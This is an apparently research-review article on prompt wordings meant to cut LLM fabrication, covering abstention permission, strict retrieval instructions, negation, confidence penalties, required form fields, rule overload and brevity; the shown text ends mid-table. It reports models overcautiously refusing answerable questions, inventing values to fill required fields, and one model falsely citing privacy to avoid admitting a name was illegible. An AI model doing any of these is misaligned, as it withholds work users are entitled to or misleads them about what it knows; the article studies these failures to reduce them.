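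The kind of question could explain some of the remaining difference. A model can tell that a detail is missing from the Book of Veyra by finding and reading one uniquely named entry, but to tell that a lease doesn't exist, it has to rule out every lease in the collection, many of which have similar parties and dates. RIKER's questions about optional items are closer to Eliav's, but Roig reports one combined rate for both kinds of question.

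The studies also differ in how many distinct questions they used. Eliav used only 20 questions about missing facts at each of six lengths, so the 5,760 attempts are 120 questions repeated across models, formats and runs. Small question sets can mislead, as happened in Roig's 2025 paper, where Qwen3 Next invented answers to 40.9% of only about 11 missing-fact questions at 32,000 tokens. Its rate was 7% in the 2026 study, which used more questions.

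### Whether the prompts allowed "not stated"

The prompts could matter as much as the questions, but the papers don't give enough detail to tell. Eliav's paper doesn't include the prompt used with the questions. Some replies were just "insufficient information", which hints that the prompt offered this phrase as an option.

Roig's 2025 paper specifies which replies count as correct, but not whether the prompt told the models they could give those replies. It does mention format instructions such as "Reply with only the number". If a question about a nonexistent lease came with that instruction and no permitted alternative, a model would have to disobey the instruction to answer correctly. This could raise the rate of invented answers, much as the request for exactly five references led models to keep inventing references.

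Neither researcher asked the same questions with and without telling the model it could say that the fact was missing. The results show that some current models rarely invent facts about a supplied document, but not how much an instruction contributes to that.

### Refusing when the answer is there

A model could also score zero invented answers by declining every question, as Eliav acknowledges, because declining was the only correct response to a question about a missing fact. Two other kinds of question in the experiment help check for this. One asked for a fact that the text contained. The other stated a false value and asked the model to confirm it, for example that a star was 500,000 kilometers wide when the text gave 412,000.

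When a question contained a false value, the models refused to answer much more often as the supplied text grew longer, even though the text contained the right value. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of these questions at 2,000 tokens and 90% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 79% at 512,000. The models rarely agreed with the false value, but they corrected it less often as the text grew longer.

Sonnet 5 also missed facts it should have found. At 512,000 tokens, it answered only 67% of the ordinary questions correctly when the book was in Markdown, a simple text format. About three-quarters of its failures were replies of "insufficient information". Part of its perfect score on questions about missing facts could just reflect a habit of declining to answer.

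Gemini 3.5 Flash did better. At the same length, it answered 93% to 100% of the ordinary questions correctly, depending on the format, and still invented nothing, so its score can't come from declining everything. In Lewis's results, the same is true of Qwen3.5-397B, which at 200,000 tokens correctly answered 95.4% of the questions about a single document and 99.7% of those about missing facts. A model with a source to work from can therefore combine high coverage with very little fabrication.

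These results don't carry over to other kinds of writing. Claude Fable 5 added unsupported claims to 90% of Takano's résumés, even though each résumé was far shorter than the documents in these tests. When asked about a missing fact, the model has a clear point at which to stop and say the fact is missing. When it rewrites a résumé, it can add an unsupported phrase to any sentence, and the job description suggests many.

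### "Answer only from the context"

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. Developers usually tell the model to answer only from these passages. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) tested how well this instruction works when the search finds nothing useful.

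One study used a set of 331 questions and answers built from Singapore government information on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. For each question, the researchers removed its answer from the collection and kept everything else. They had already filtered out overlapping questions, so the remaining material was related but shouldn't have contained the answer, and the right response was always to abstain.

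The experiment used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. With the basic prompt, the model had to cite its sources and indicate when it found no relevant information. With the strict prompt, it had to rely solely on the context and explicitly abstain if the information was unavailable. Both prompts let the model report that the answer was missing, so the experiment compares a mild instruction with a firm one.

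Foo and colleagues report how often the model abstained and how many of its other answers were at least partly correct. Multiplying these gives the results per 100 questions:

| Material in the prompt | Instruction | Abstained | At least partly correct | Mostly incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most similar items | Basic | 40 | 18 | 42 |
| Five most similar items | Strict | 61 | 13 | 26 |
| Whole remaining collection | Basic | 27 | 19 | 54 |
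| Whole remaining collection | Strict | 49 | 13 | 38 |

The strict wording raised abstention by 21 to 23 points, a large effect for a change of prompt. But GPT-4o still answered 39% of the questions with five items and 51% with the whole collection, despite an explicit instruction not to. A third prompt presented the context as a narrator's statement and asked for the narrator's opinion. With the whole collection, it did little better than the basic prompt, and with five items it did slightly worse.

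Whether the strict prompt improved the answers depends on how they are judged. On factuality, the answers GPT-4o still gave were hardly more reliable than before. The share that were at least partly correct rose from 30% to 33% with five items and fell from 26% to 25% with the whole collection. This looks much like abstaining at random, since the model wasn't mainly withholding its worst answers.

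Every answer counted as unfaithful, including the correct ones, so each additional abstention was an improvement by that measure. In a demonstration with facts about space missions, the model correctly named Apollo 17 as the longest Apollo mission, although this wasn't in any of the supplied items. A government office might still want its chatbot to withhold answers that aren't in the supplied text, because the office can't tell which of them are correct.

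Supplying the whole collection instead of five items lowered abstention, though by less than the strict wording raised it. Under the basic prompt, GPT-4o abstained on 40% of the questions with five items and 27% with the whole collection, perhaps because a larger collection offers more related facts from which to infer an answer. With no material, the model abstained on only 2%, so even irrelevant passages seem to have acted as a cue that an answer could be missing.

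Foo and colleagues didn't measure lost coverage, since no question had its answer in the context. A strict prompt might make the model abstain even when the context has the right passage, if the passage uses different words from the question. Slobodkin and colleagues' hint also made answers to answerable questions somewhat worse. A developer can check for lost coverage by putting the removed answers back in the context and running both prompts again.

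## Which wordings work best?

The strict prompt in Foo and colleagues' experiment both offered the reply "I don't know" and banned outside knowledge, so we can't tell from the results which instruction made GPT-4o abstain more. The basic prompt offered only "no citation", which a model can add to an answer it gives from memory.

The experiments that come closest to changing one part of a prompt at a time suggest that prompts work best when they give the model an explicit alternative to answering. They don't identify a single best sentence, because the same sentence can make one model more careful and make another abstain on almost everything.

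### Permission to abstain

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested several prompts on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. One simply asked for an answer, and another told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Their own prompt, I-CALM, had three parts:

- a request for a confidence score with each answer
- a statement that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4
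- five principles, including "Always tell the truth" and "Do not make assumptions without evidence"

Zong and colleagues report how many questions each model attempted and what share of its answers were wrong. Per 100 questions, this works out as:

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" allowed | 23 | 6 | 71 |
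| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" allowed | 48 | 23 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 48 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 31 | 66 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" allowed | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 22 | 23 | 55 |

A single sentence giving the model permission to abstain worked as well as the whole I-CALM prompt on Gemini, but it made Llama decline almost every question.

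The best prompt for GPT-5 mini depends on how the harm of a wrong answer compares with the benefit of a right one. I-CALM gave about 14 more right answers than the simple permission, and about 14 more wrong ones, so the simple permission is better if the harm is greater than the benefit. I-CALM is better if the harm is between about 0.3 and 1 times the benefit, and the bare question is better below that.

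Zong and colleagues also removed parts of I-CALM one at a time. When they removed the request for a confidence score, GPT-5 mini answered 25% of questions instead of 56%. Asking for the score apparently kept the model from abstaining on questions it could answer.

Without the five principles, the model answered 68 questions and got about 29 wrong. The principles therefore removed about 9 wrong answers and about 3 right ones. That is a much larger effect than Simhi and colleagues found for requests to be truthful, but they tested only questions their models could already answer.

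Most of this improvement probably came from a higher confidence threshold for answering. All the prompts that Zong and colleagues tried on GPT-5 mini fell close to a single curve of errors against abstentions. When they ignored the model's decisions about when to answer and kept only its most confident answers, 32% were wrong, compared with 36% of the same number of answers under I-CALM. A developer using GPT-5 mini could therefore do slightly better by asking for a confidence score and applying the cutoff in software. On Llama, I-CALM did better than the cutoff, with 52% of answers wrong rather than 57%.

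### Citations, quotations and "according to"

In Naboulsi's experiment, asking for citations raised the estimated share of replies with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74% in the fine-tuned models. Giving models permission to abstain seldom led them to abstain outright, but it cut the share of replies with any citation from 68% to 32% across all models, including the base ones. That drop alone doesn't show how many of the missing citations would have been fabricated.

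Anthropic gives both kinds of advice in a guide for developers who use Claude. It recommends explicitly allowing the model to say "I don't know", and claims that this "can drastically reduce false information". The guide gives no data, but the results for GPT-5 mini and Llama support that claim. They also show that the model can withhold many right answers, a drawback the guide doesn't mention.

The guide's advice on quotations applies to supplied documents. For texts of more than 20,000 tokens, it suggests having Claude extract relevant quotations word for word, then base its analysis only on those. It also suggests having Claude look for a quotation to support each claim after drafting, and delete any claim without one.

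Software can check that each quotation appears in the document, but an exact quotation may not support the claim next to it. Extracting quotations first could also cause omissions, since a fact that Claude doesn't extract can't appear in the analysis. Anthropic's sample prompt for a press release partly addresses this by having Claude leave empty brackets wherever it deletes a claim, so an editor can see that something is missing.

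An older technique asks a model to draw on a familiar source without supplying it. In *According to* (2023), Weller and colleagues added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions. They measured the results with the QUIP-Score, which takes every run of 25 characters in an answer and calculates the share that appear verbatim in a trusted collection of text. *Verifiable by Design* (2024), which later used the same score to train models to quote, writes it as

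QUIP = runs found in the collection / all runs in the answer.

With Text-Davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, the added phrase raised the QUIP-Score by around 15% and task scores by 5% to 20%. Prompts that discouraged grounding generally lowered the QUIP-Score. This shows that a few words can make a model reproduce more of a source it saw in training.

But a model can reproduce more of a source and still be wrong. Suppose it copies a 200-character sentence from Wikipedia and changes all four digits of a year. The sentence has 176 runs of 25 characters, and only 28 include a changed digit, so the false sentence could still score 84%. A correct paraphrase could score close to zero. The gains in task scores are better evidence that the phrase helped, though they come from models that are now very old.

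### Do "do not" statements backfire?

A popular piece of advice is to avoid "do not" in prompts, because naming an unwanted thing supposedly makes the model more likely to produce it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this with 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered each prompt with and without a line such as 'Do not use the word "Paris" anywhere in your answer.'

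The model broke the rule more often when the forbidden word was the natural answer. The word appeared in 5% of answers written under the rule when its probability without the rule was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%.

The 44% failure rate isn't strong support for the popular advice, because the model would have used those words at least 80% of the time without the rule. Rana's averages imply that the prohibition lowered their probability by about 56 percentage points. For words that were already unlikely, it made almost no difference on average. Naming a word can backfire, but it usually didn't in this experiment, where the probability rose on about 16% of all prompts.

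"Do not hallucinate" also doesn't name a particular false statement, so it can't make one more likely in the way that "do not say Paris" might make a model say Paris. That concern applies more to a line such as "do not say that the candidate has an MBA", which puts a specific invention into the prompt. The best evidence that prohibitions can reduce fabrication is still Takano's résumé experiment, which used rules about what not to add or change.

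That leaves the possibility that a positive wording would work even better. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, compared ways of asking for an answer of an exact length. With N as the required number of words, eleven models complied at these average rates:

| Instruction | Compliance |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
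| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |

The double negative in the last row did as well as the positive instruction, so negation alone can't explain the differences. Zhan and colleagues also tried a positive sentence that put the number at the end: "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." It reduced compliance from 54.9% to 36.7% in the nine models they tested it on, almost as large a drop as the worst "avoid" sentence caused. Whether an instruction is short and direct may matter more than whether it contains "not".

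*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested rules that programmers write for AI coding agents. In two combinations of model and coding tool, agents followed prohibitions significantly less often than direct instructions. Conditional rules also did badly. Claude Opus 5 followed them 64.2% of the time, compared with 78.0% for direct instructions, and adding a reason to a direct instruction made no difference to its compliance. "Say so if you do not know" is conditional, so it might have the same weakness. But Qwen3-Coder-Next followed fewer than 1.5% of the rules in any wording, which suggests that the choice of model can matter far more than the wording.

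Current models do have trouble with negation in general. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted a negative, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. Models repeated their answers more often when they had been more confident in them originally. Rana similarly found that the most likely words are the hardest to forbid.

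The word "not" does affect models. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that negation consistently shifts a model's internal preferences in the right direction, even when the shift is too small to change the answer.

### The white bear comparison

People who say that prohibitions backfire often compare models to humans. In a well-known psychology experiment, researchers told people not to think of a white bear, and they found it hard not to. One explanation is that people have to check their thoughts for the bear, which brings it to mind.

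Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for a similar effect in nine open models. In each prompt, they introduced a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word, and followed this with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most of the models, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of text. Mann and colleagues call this "ironic rebound".

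The rebound may come from mentioning the word rather than forbidding it. Words that have just appeared in a text are often more likely to appear again, and the comparison prompts left out the whole instruction, so they can't separate the two effects. Most of the models were also small or old, including GPT-2 Small from 2019, and the newer GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

Evidence about how models handle negation also counts against the comparison. According to Yoon and colleagues, research suggests that people process a negative by first bringing the original meaning to mind and then using it to work out what to exclude. In the models whose internals they examined, a negative instead weakened the retrieval of the original answer and strengthened a default alternative, such as Paris in place of Madrid. Models may repeat a forbidden answer because this suppression is too weak, without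 any equivalent of a person watching for a thought.

### Telling a model to use examples that don't exist

Null-shot prompting seems to support the opposite approach, because it encourages a model to act on something false. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) began the prompt by telling the model to use the examples in an "Examples" section that did not exist. This sometimes raised scores in tests of eight models on six kinds of task, and the paper presents it as a way to exploit hallucination. In some cases, the model pointed out that the section was missing.

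The experiment didn't test a prohibition, so it doesn't show that telling a model not to hallucinate would lower its scores. It also measured success on tasks, and a model could solve more problems while inventing more examples. The sentence may have helped by prompting the model to draw on similar problems from its training, which is one interpretation the paper suggests. That could improve a model's answer to a mathematics problem without making the model more reliable about a court case.

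### Stating the price of a wrong answer

The instruction "Say so if you are unsure" doesn't specify how confident the model must be to answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed that prompts specify this with a scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the user requires.

If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is

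q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence, q, is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering. At 70%, it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain.

A prompt that states a penalty of λ points therefore sets a threshold of λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of two points requires 67% confidence, and a penalty of 100 requires 99%.

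*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow this rule, using stated penalties of up to 100 points and three sets of questions, ranging from school mathematics to HLE, a very hard exam. The models answered nearly every question, whatever the penalty. On HLE, GPT-5 mini's average stated confidence was 67% with penalties of 10 or more, although the rule requires 91% confidence to answer even when the penalty is 10. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

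Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was too low. This raised GPT-5 mini's average score on HLE, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models in this comparison improved, but all still scored below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining. The models had given some wrong answers with very high confidence, so even following the rule perfectly would not have raised their scores to zero.

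Stating the threshold as a percentage can work better, but the wording matters. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to answer a multiple-choice question only if their confidence was above a given percentage, and otherwise to choose an option to ask for help. The wording used for GPT-4o mostly failed on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%, so a single failed prompt doesn't prove that a model can't follow a threshold.

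Results in I-CALM also suggest that models respond to wording more than to arithmetic. Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded far more to changes in the reward for abstaining than to changes in the penalty for wrong answers, although a model that calculated its expected score would treat a reward for abstaining like a larger penalty. For example, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, answering has the higher expected score only above 70% confidence. Subtracting 0.4 from all three gives 0.6, −1.4 and 0, which leaves that threshold unchanged. Even with the reward, only about 64% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right, below the 70% needed to justify answering.

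Training can make a model respond to a confidence target stated in the prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with a different target in each prompt and a matching penalty. An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed, apparently because the training algorithm rescaled the scores in a way that mostly hid the penalty's size. After He and colleagues fixed this, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks. The share of answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

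### A system message found by optimization

Researchers can have an algorithm search for a system message that reduces hallucination, instead of testing sentences one by one. *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (2023) introduced one such method, SynTra. The algorithm adjusts the system message to reduce hallucination on an artificial task, such as retrieving names, that can supply large amounts of data. Researchers then use the resulting message on realistic tasks.

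The learned part of SynTra's system message consists of numbers that the model processes as if they were text, so it needn't correspond to any English sentence. SynTra lowered the hallucination rate across a set of realistic tasks, which suggests that a system message can help on tasks other than the one used to create it. But the benefit was smaller on realistic tasks than on artificial ones, and the original method doesn't work on models available only through an API. The researchers also didn't know which properties of an artificial task caused the improvement, so their result doesn't give prompt writers a phrase to copy.

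## What makes a model ignore the instruction?

Developers usually combine an instruction not to make things up with other demands, such as completing a form, keeping the reply very short or following dozens of other rules. When a fact is missing, the model may be unable to follow that instruction and also meet the other demands.

### Forms with required fields

Many programs need a model's reply as data instead of prose. A program that tracks complaints might have the model fill in a form with fields for the customer's mood, main complaints and a typical quotation. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what models do when the information for such a form doesn't exist.

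The main test used 40 social media posts. Each post came with its number of likes and replies (12,400 and 870 in one example) but not the text of the replies. The models had to describe how people were reacting. Any specific description was a fabrication, because the number of replies doesn't show what people think.

Thirteen models answered the same question in three formats:

- two to four sentences of prose
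- a JSON form with an escape option, which let the model enter "insufficient_evidence" or leave a field empty
- a JSON form with required fields, where the model had to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and give a representative quotation

This is how often they fabricated an answer, usually over 40 trials per format:

| Model | Prose | Form with escape option | Form with required fields |
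|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest evidence that the format alone can cause fabrication. When it answered in prose, it almost always stated that it had no reply data. When it had to fill in required fields, it invented an answer all 40 times, for example by reporting that opinion was "mixed" and listing three themes from replies it had not been given. It could evidently detect that the data was missing, but the form had no place to report this.

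### Why the escape option often went unused

The escape option solved the problem for GPT-5.5 because GPT-5.5 already recognized that it lacked evidence. Most of the open-weight models didn't show this ability even in prose, where they were free to admit ignorance, so giving them another way to admit it made little difference. Gemma 4 26B was the only open-weight model that clearly improved, and the smaller Gemma fabricated more often with the escape option than in prose.

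Usman also tested five of the open-weight models with constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the form's rules. The models could no longer refuse in prose, but they could still enter "insufficient_evidence". They fabricated in all of about 200 trials. They entered "insufficient_evidence" 12 times, but only in a field for how controversial the post was, and they still invented a sentiment, themes and a reaction.

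Usman concludes that the models noticed the option and chose not to use it when that would have meant giving up an answer. But 12 cases, nine of them from Qwen2.5 7B, are weak evidence for this. Another possible explanation is that the like and reply counts make a positive mood easier to guess than a level of controversy. Still, the result shows that developers can't assume a model will use an escape option just because the form includes one.

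### Closed lists and free text

A second test used 20 customer support tickets. Each gave details such as the ticket's priority and the number of earlier contacts, but where the customer's words should have been, it said "call audio not transcribed". GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0% of trials in prose, 0% with the escape option and 100% with required fields. Its fabrications depended heavily on the type of field:

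| Required field | Type | Forms with an invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's mood | Choice from a fixed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum number of entries | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quotation | Free text | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 could write "no quote available" where the quotation should go because the field was free text. If a field only allows choices from a list, and none of them means "unknown", the model can't give a valid answer without making a claim about the customer.

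These counts also make the 100% figure less alarming. Most of the forms had only one invented value, and it could be a reasonable guess. GPT-5.5 described a customer with a high-priority ticket and three earlier contacts as "frustrated", which may well have been true. The paper's abstract says the model "quotes customers it never heard", but it invented no quotes on these tickets. But even a reasonable guess can mislead, because someone who later reads the database can't tell it from a mood the model found in a transcript.

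Required fields cause similar trouble when a model operates other software. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025), a set of safety tests from Giskard, tested how well 17 models turned users' requests into commands for a software tool. Accuracy fell most when the user left out a required value, because the models tended to invent it instead of holding back the command. In an example from *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), the tool needs a person's name and age, but the user gives only the name. The Siri prompt's rule against guessing flight numbers addresses the same kind of error. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports little progress in newer models outside Google's Gemini family.

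### What a refusal costs

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% on the required form because it refused to fill it in, writing a paragraph in all 40 trials to explain why it couldn't complete the fields honestly. Opus 4.8 refused in 39 of 53 trials. On the support tickets, none of the three Claude models invented anything, though Sonnet 4.6 had fabricated in 90% of trials with the social media posts. When the tickets included a transcript, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals weren't indiscriminate.

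But a program that expects JSON can't use a paragraph of prose, and it may crash or lose the record unless the developer has planned for this. Usman calls this problem the "refusal tax". On the tickets, Opus reduced it by returning valid JSON in its own format, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. The JSON still lacked the required fields, but a developer could write code to recognize it and send the ticket to a person.

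Developers can use constrained decoding to prevent prose refusals. It should also eliminate formatting faults such as stray commas and cut-off JSON. In *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of how well models extract data from documents, such faults caused 39% of the errors when a prompt alone specified the format. Constrained decoding also stops a model from skipping a field or leaving it empty when the form requires a value. Usman tried it only on open-weight models, so we don't know what Haiku or Opus would write if they couldn't refuse.

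GPT-5.5 with the escape option was the only combination of model and format in the main test that produced no fabrications and no broken forms. Adding an "unknown" entry to every required list is therefore an easy first step, but developers need to test whether their model uses it.

### An instruction against a required field

Usman also tested an instruction not to infer sentiment and to say explicitly when there was no data on people's reactions. In prose, this cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models tested (GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models). Opus mostly avoided fabrication with or without it. Phi-4 went from fabricating every time to never fabricating, but it did so by leaving every field empty.

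The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks. The prose result comes from an earlier version of the task, so the two effects aren't directly comparable. Usman also ran only ten trials per model when fields were required. A model that fabricated in all ten could still have a true fabrication rate as low as about 72%, so the instruction may have helped a little without it showing in the results.

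Still, GPT-5.5 fabricated in all ten trials with or without the instruction, while an escape option eliminated the fabrications even without the instruction. Without that option, the developer's prompt was contradictory, because no reply could both complete the form and obey the instruction. GPT-5.5 completed the form, while Phi-4 obeyed the instruction. Usman suggests that training enforces format rules more strictly than it encourages abstention. The paper doesn't report testing the instruction together with the escape option, which would be the obvious combination to try on the models that ignored the option.

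### One rule among many

An instruction can also fail in a prompt whose rules don't contradict each other, simply because there are so many of them. Eliav asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a set number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or prohibited particular words. Software checked every rule. The table shows the share of essays that followed all of them, with 160 essays for each model and number of rules:

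| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

With 80 rules, only 4 of the 800 essays followed them all, but any single rule, including one against fabrication, could still work most of the time. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will follow all 80 in only 0.95^80, or about 1.7%, of its essays.

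Arithmetic explains only part of this. Eliav also looked at the five permanent rules separately and found that the models almost never followed all five once the prompt contained 80 rules. The added rules must have made at least one of those five harder to follow. The word-count range is a likely candidate, since a short essay has limited space for dozens of required words.

Eliav tested only rules that software can check exactly, so crowding might affect an anti-fabrication instruction differently. The effect might be smaller because the instruction seldom competes with minor style rules, such as one about exclamation marks. It might also be larger, because judging whether each claim has support is harder than avoiding a word. The same models never invented a missing fact in Eliav's other experiment, but that experiment didn't combine missing facts with a long list of rules.

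Even a small drop in compliance could matter for an instruction not to hallucinate. Leaving a required word out of 1 essay in 20 is usually harmless, but inventing a court case at that rate isn't. In the apparent Siri prompt, each rule against fabrication is one of a great many.

Eliav recommends redesigning a prompt once it reaches about 40 rules, for example by splitting the task into steps or adding a separate check, but didn't test whether this restores compliance. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message doesn't reliably help. With 160 rules, it raised the share that Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 percentage points but lowered the share that Gemini followed by 8.7 points.

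### Demands for brevity

Apple's mail prompt included both a 50-word limit on replies and an instruction not to hallucinate. The two can conflict because asking for brevity can make a model less likely to correct a false assumption, although a short reply also has less room for invented details.

Le Jeune and colleagues tested this with questions based on satire and other unreliable material. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. In a sample bad answer, the model names Italy and describes a confidential agreement between the Italian and French leaders. The researchers compared neutral system prompts with versions that asked the model to be brief or concise, or to answer "in a few words". Eleven of the 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did significantly worse when asked to be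 brief, with drops of up to 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant change.

Dora suggests that the models had too little space to reject the premise, explain the error and give accurate information. Space can't be the only reason, because "No country has announced such a plan" is seven words long. Asking for an answer in a few words may also imply that a short answer exists, such as the name of a country. If so, it might help to tell the model it can say the premise is false. The researchers didn't test this, or any other instruction against fabrication, together with the request for brevity.

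All 17 models date from early 2025 or before, and none was a reasoning model. Berenstein reports that later reasoning models were no better than others at resisting false premises hidden in a question, but gives no new figures on the effect of asking for brevity.

Shorter answers can be more accurate when the model chooses which facts to include. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of different lengths and checked each claim against Wikipedia and Google. About 94.5% of the claims in 100-word biographies were correct, compared with about 90.5% in 500-word ones. If the number of claims grew in proportion to length, the longer biographies contained nearly nine times as many false claims.

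To test whether early mistakes caused later ones, the researchers changed a fact in the first sentence, such as a date of birth. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as before, at 91.2% compared with 90.8%. They concluded that later mistakes occurred mainly because the model ran out of facts it could produce reliably and moved on to less certain ones.

A length limit can also help with reasoning. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026), a limit raised the accuracy of large models by 26 percentage points on 115 problems. Hakim selected these problems because large models did worse on them than small ones, so the gain would probably be much smaller on ordinary problems. The problems also all had correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show how brevity affects fabrication when no answer exists.

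A length limit that improves a model's biographies could also make it worse at rejecting false claims, so a developer who wants short replies should test the model on questions with false premises as well as ordinary ones.

### Insistence and confidence

A user's confident tone can also push a model towards a false answer. In *Phare*, 10 of the 17 models were significantly worse at rejecting false or controversial claims when users stated them confidently, as in "I firmly believe that", than when users sounded unsure. The largest drop was 15%.

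More pressure to answer doesn't always produce more fabrication. *Tone Matters* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 600 artificial images that lacked a key detail. Some showed a name badge with unreadable text or a clock without hands. The models received five increasingly insistent prompts. The mildest asked whether the name or time was clearly visible. The next three began "Please attempt to transcribe", "Accurately transcribe" and "You are required to provide". The harshest ordered the model to answer "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

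Fabrication rose sharply between the first and second prompts in all three models. It later fell between the second and third levels of pressure in Qwen3-VL-8B, between the third and fourth in Qwen2-VL-7B, and between the fourth and fifth in MiniCPM-V 2.6.

The first increase may have little to do with tone. The mildest prompt was a yes-or-no question, so "no" was a complete and correct answer. The second was a request for a transcription, which implies that there is something to transcribe.

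Hong and colleagues suggest that very forceful prompts can trigger a model's safety training and make it refuse. That could explain some of the later drops in fabrication, but such a refusal isn't necessarily honest. In one example, a model given the harshest prompt cited privacy and declined to disclose the name on a badge. This counts as avoiding fabrication, even though it falsely implies that the model could read the name, which was illegible.

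*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to nine models and 800 images. Several models again fabricated most at an intermediate level of pressure. Some almost never claimed to see an absent object, however insistent the prompt, but readily invented text or times. With the harshest prompt, most models gave a false time for nearly every unreadable clock, so an aggressive tone does not protect against fabrication. Neither experiment included an instruction not to fabricate, so they show how pressure affects fabrication but not whether pressure can override such an instruction.

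Pressure in a prompt may also matter less than a calm assumption that the task is possible. When Dasu and colleagues tested impossible programming requests, models hallucinated less often if the prompt mentioned a deadline or said a senior colleague had asked for the work than if it presented the task as routine.

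## What does a more careful model leave out?

A model that follows an instruction not to fabricate may make fewer true statements as well as fewer false ones. Counting how often it declines to answer captures only part of that loss, because in a longer text it can leave out one fact or state another vaguely, and the text will still look complete.

### Four ways to lose content

Suppose a user supplies some articles about Amelia Earhart and asks for a short profile. The model's draft includes the sentence "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897". Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, use this sentence to show that a model can be unsure of one detail and confident about the rest. If the model doubts the date, it could respond in any of these ways:

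| What the model does | What it writes | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | "I can't confirm the details of her life." | Everything |
| Drops the fact | "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator." | The date |
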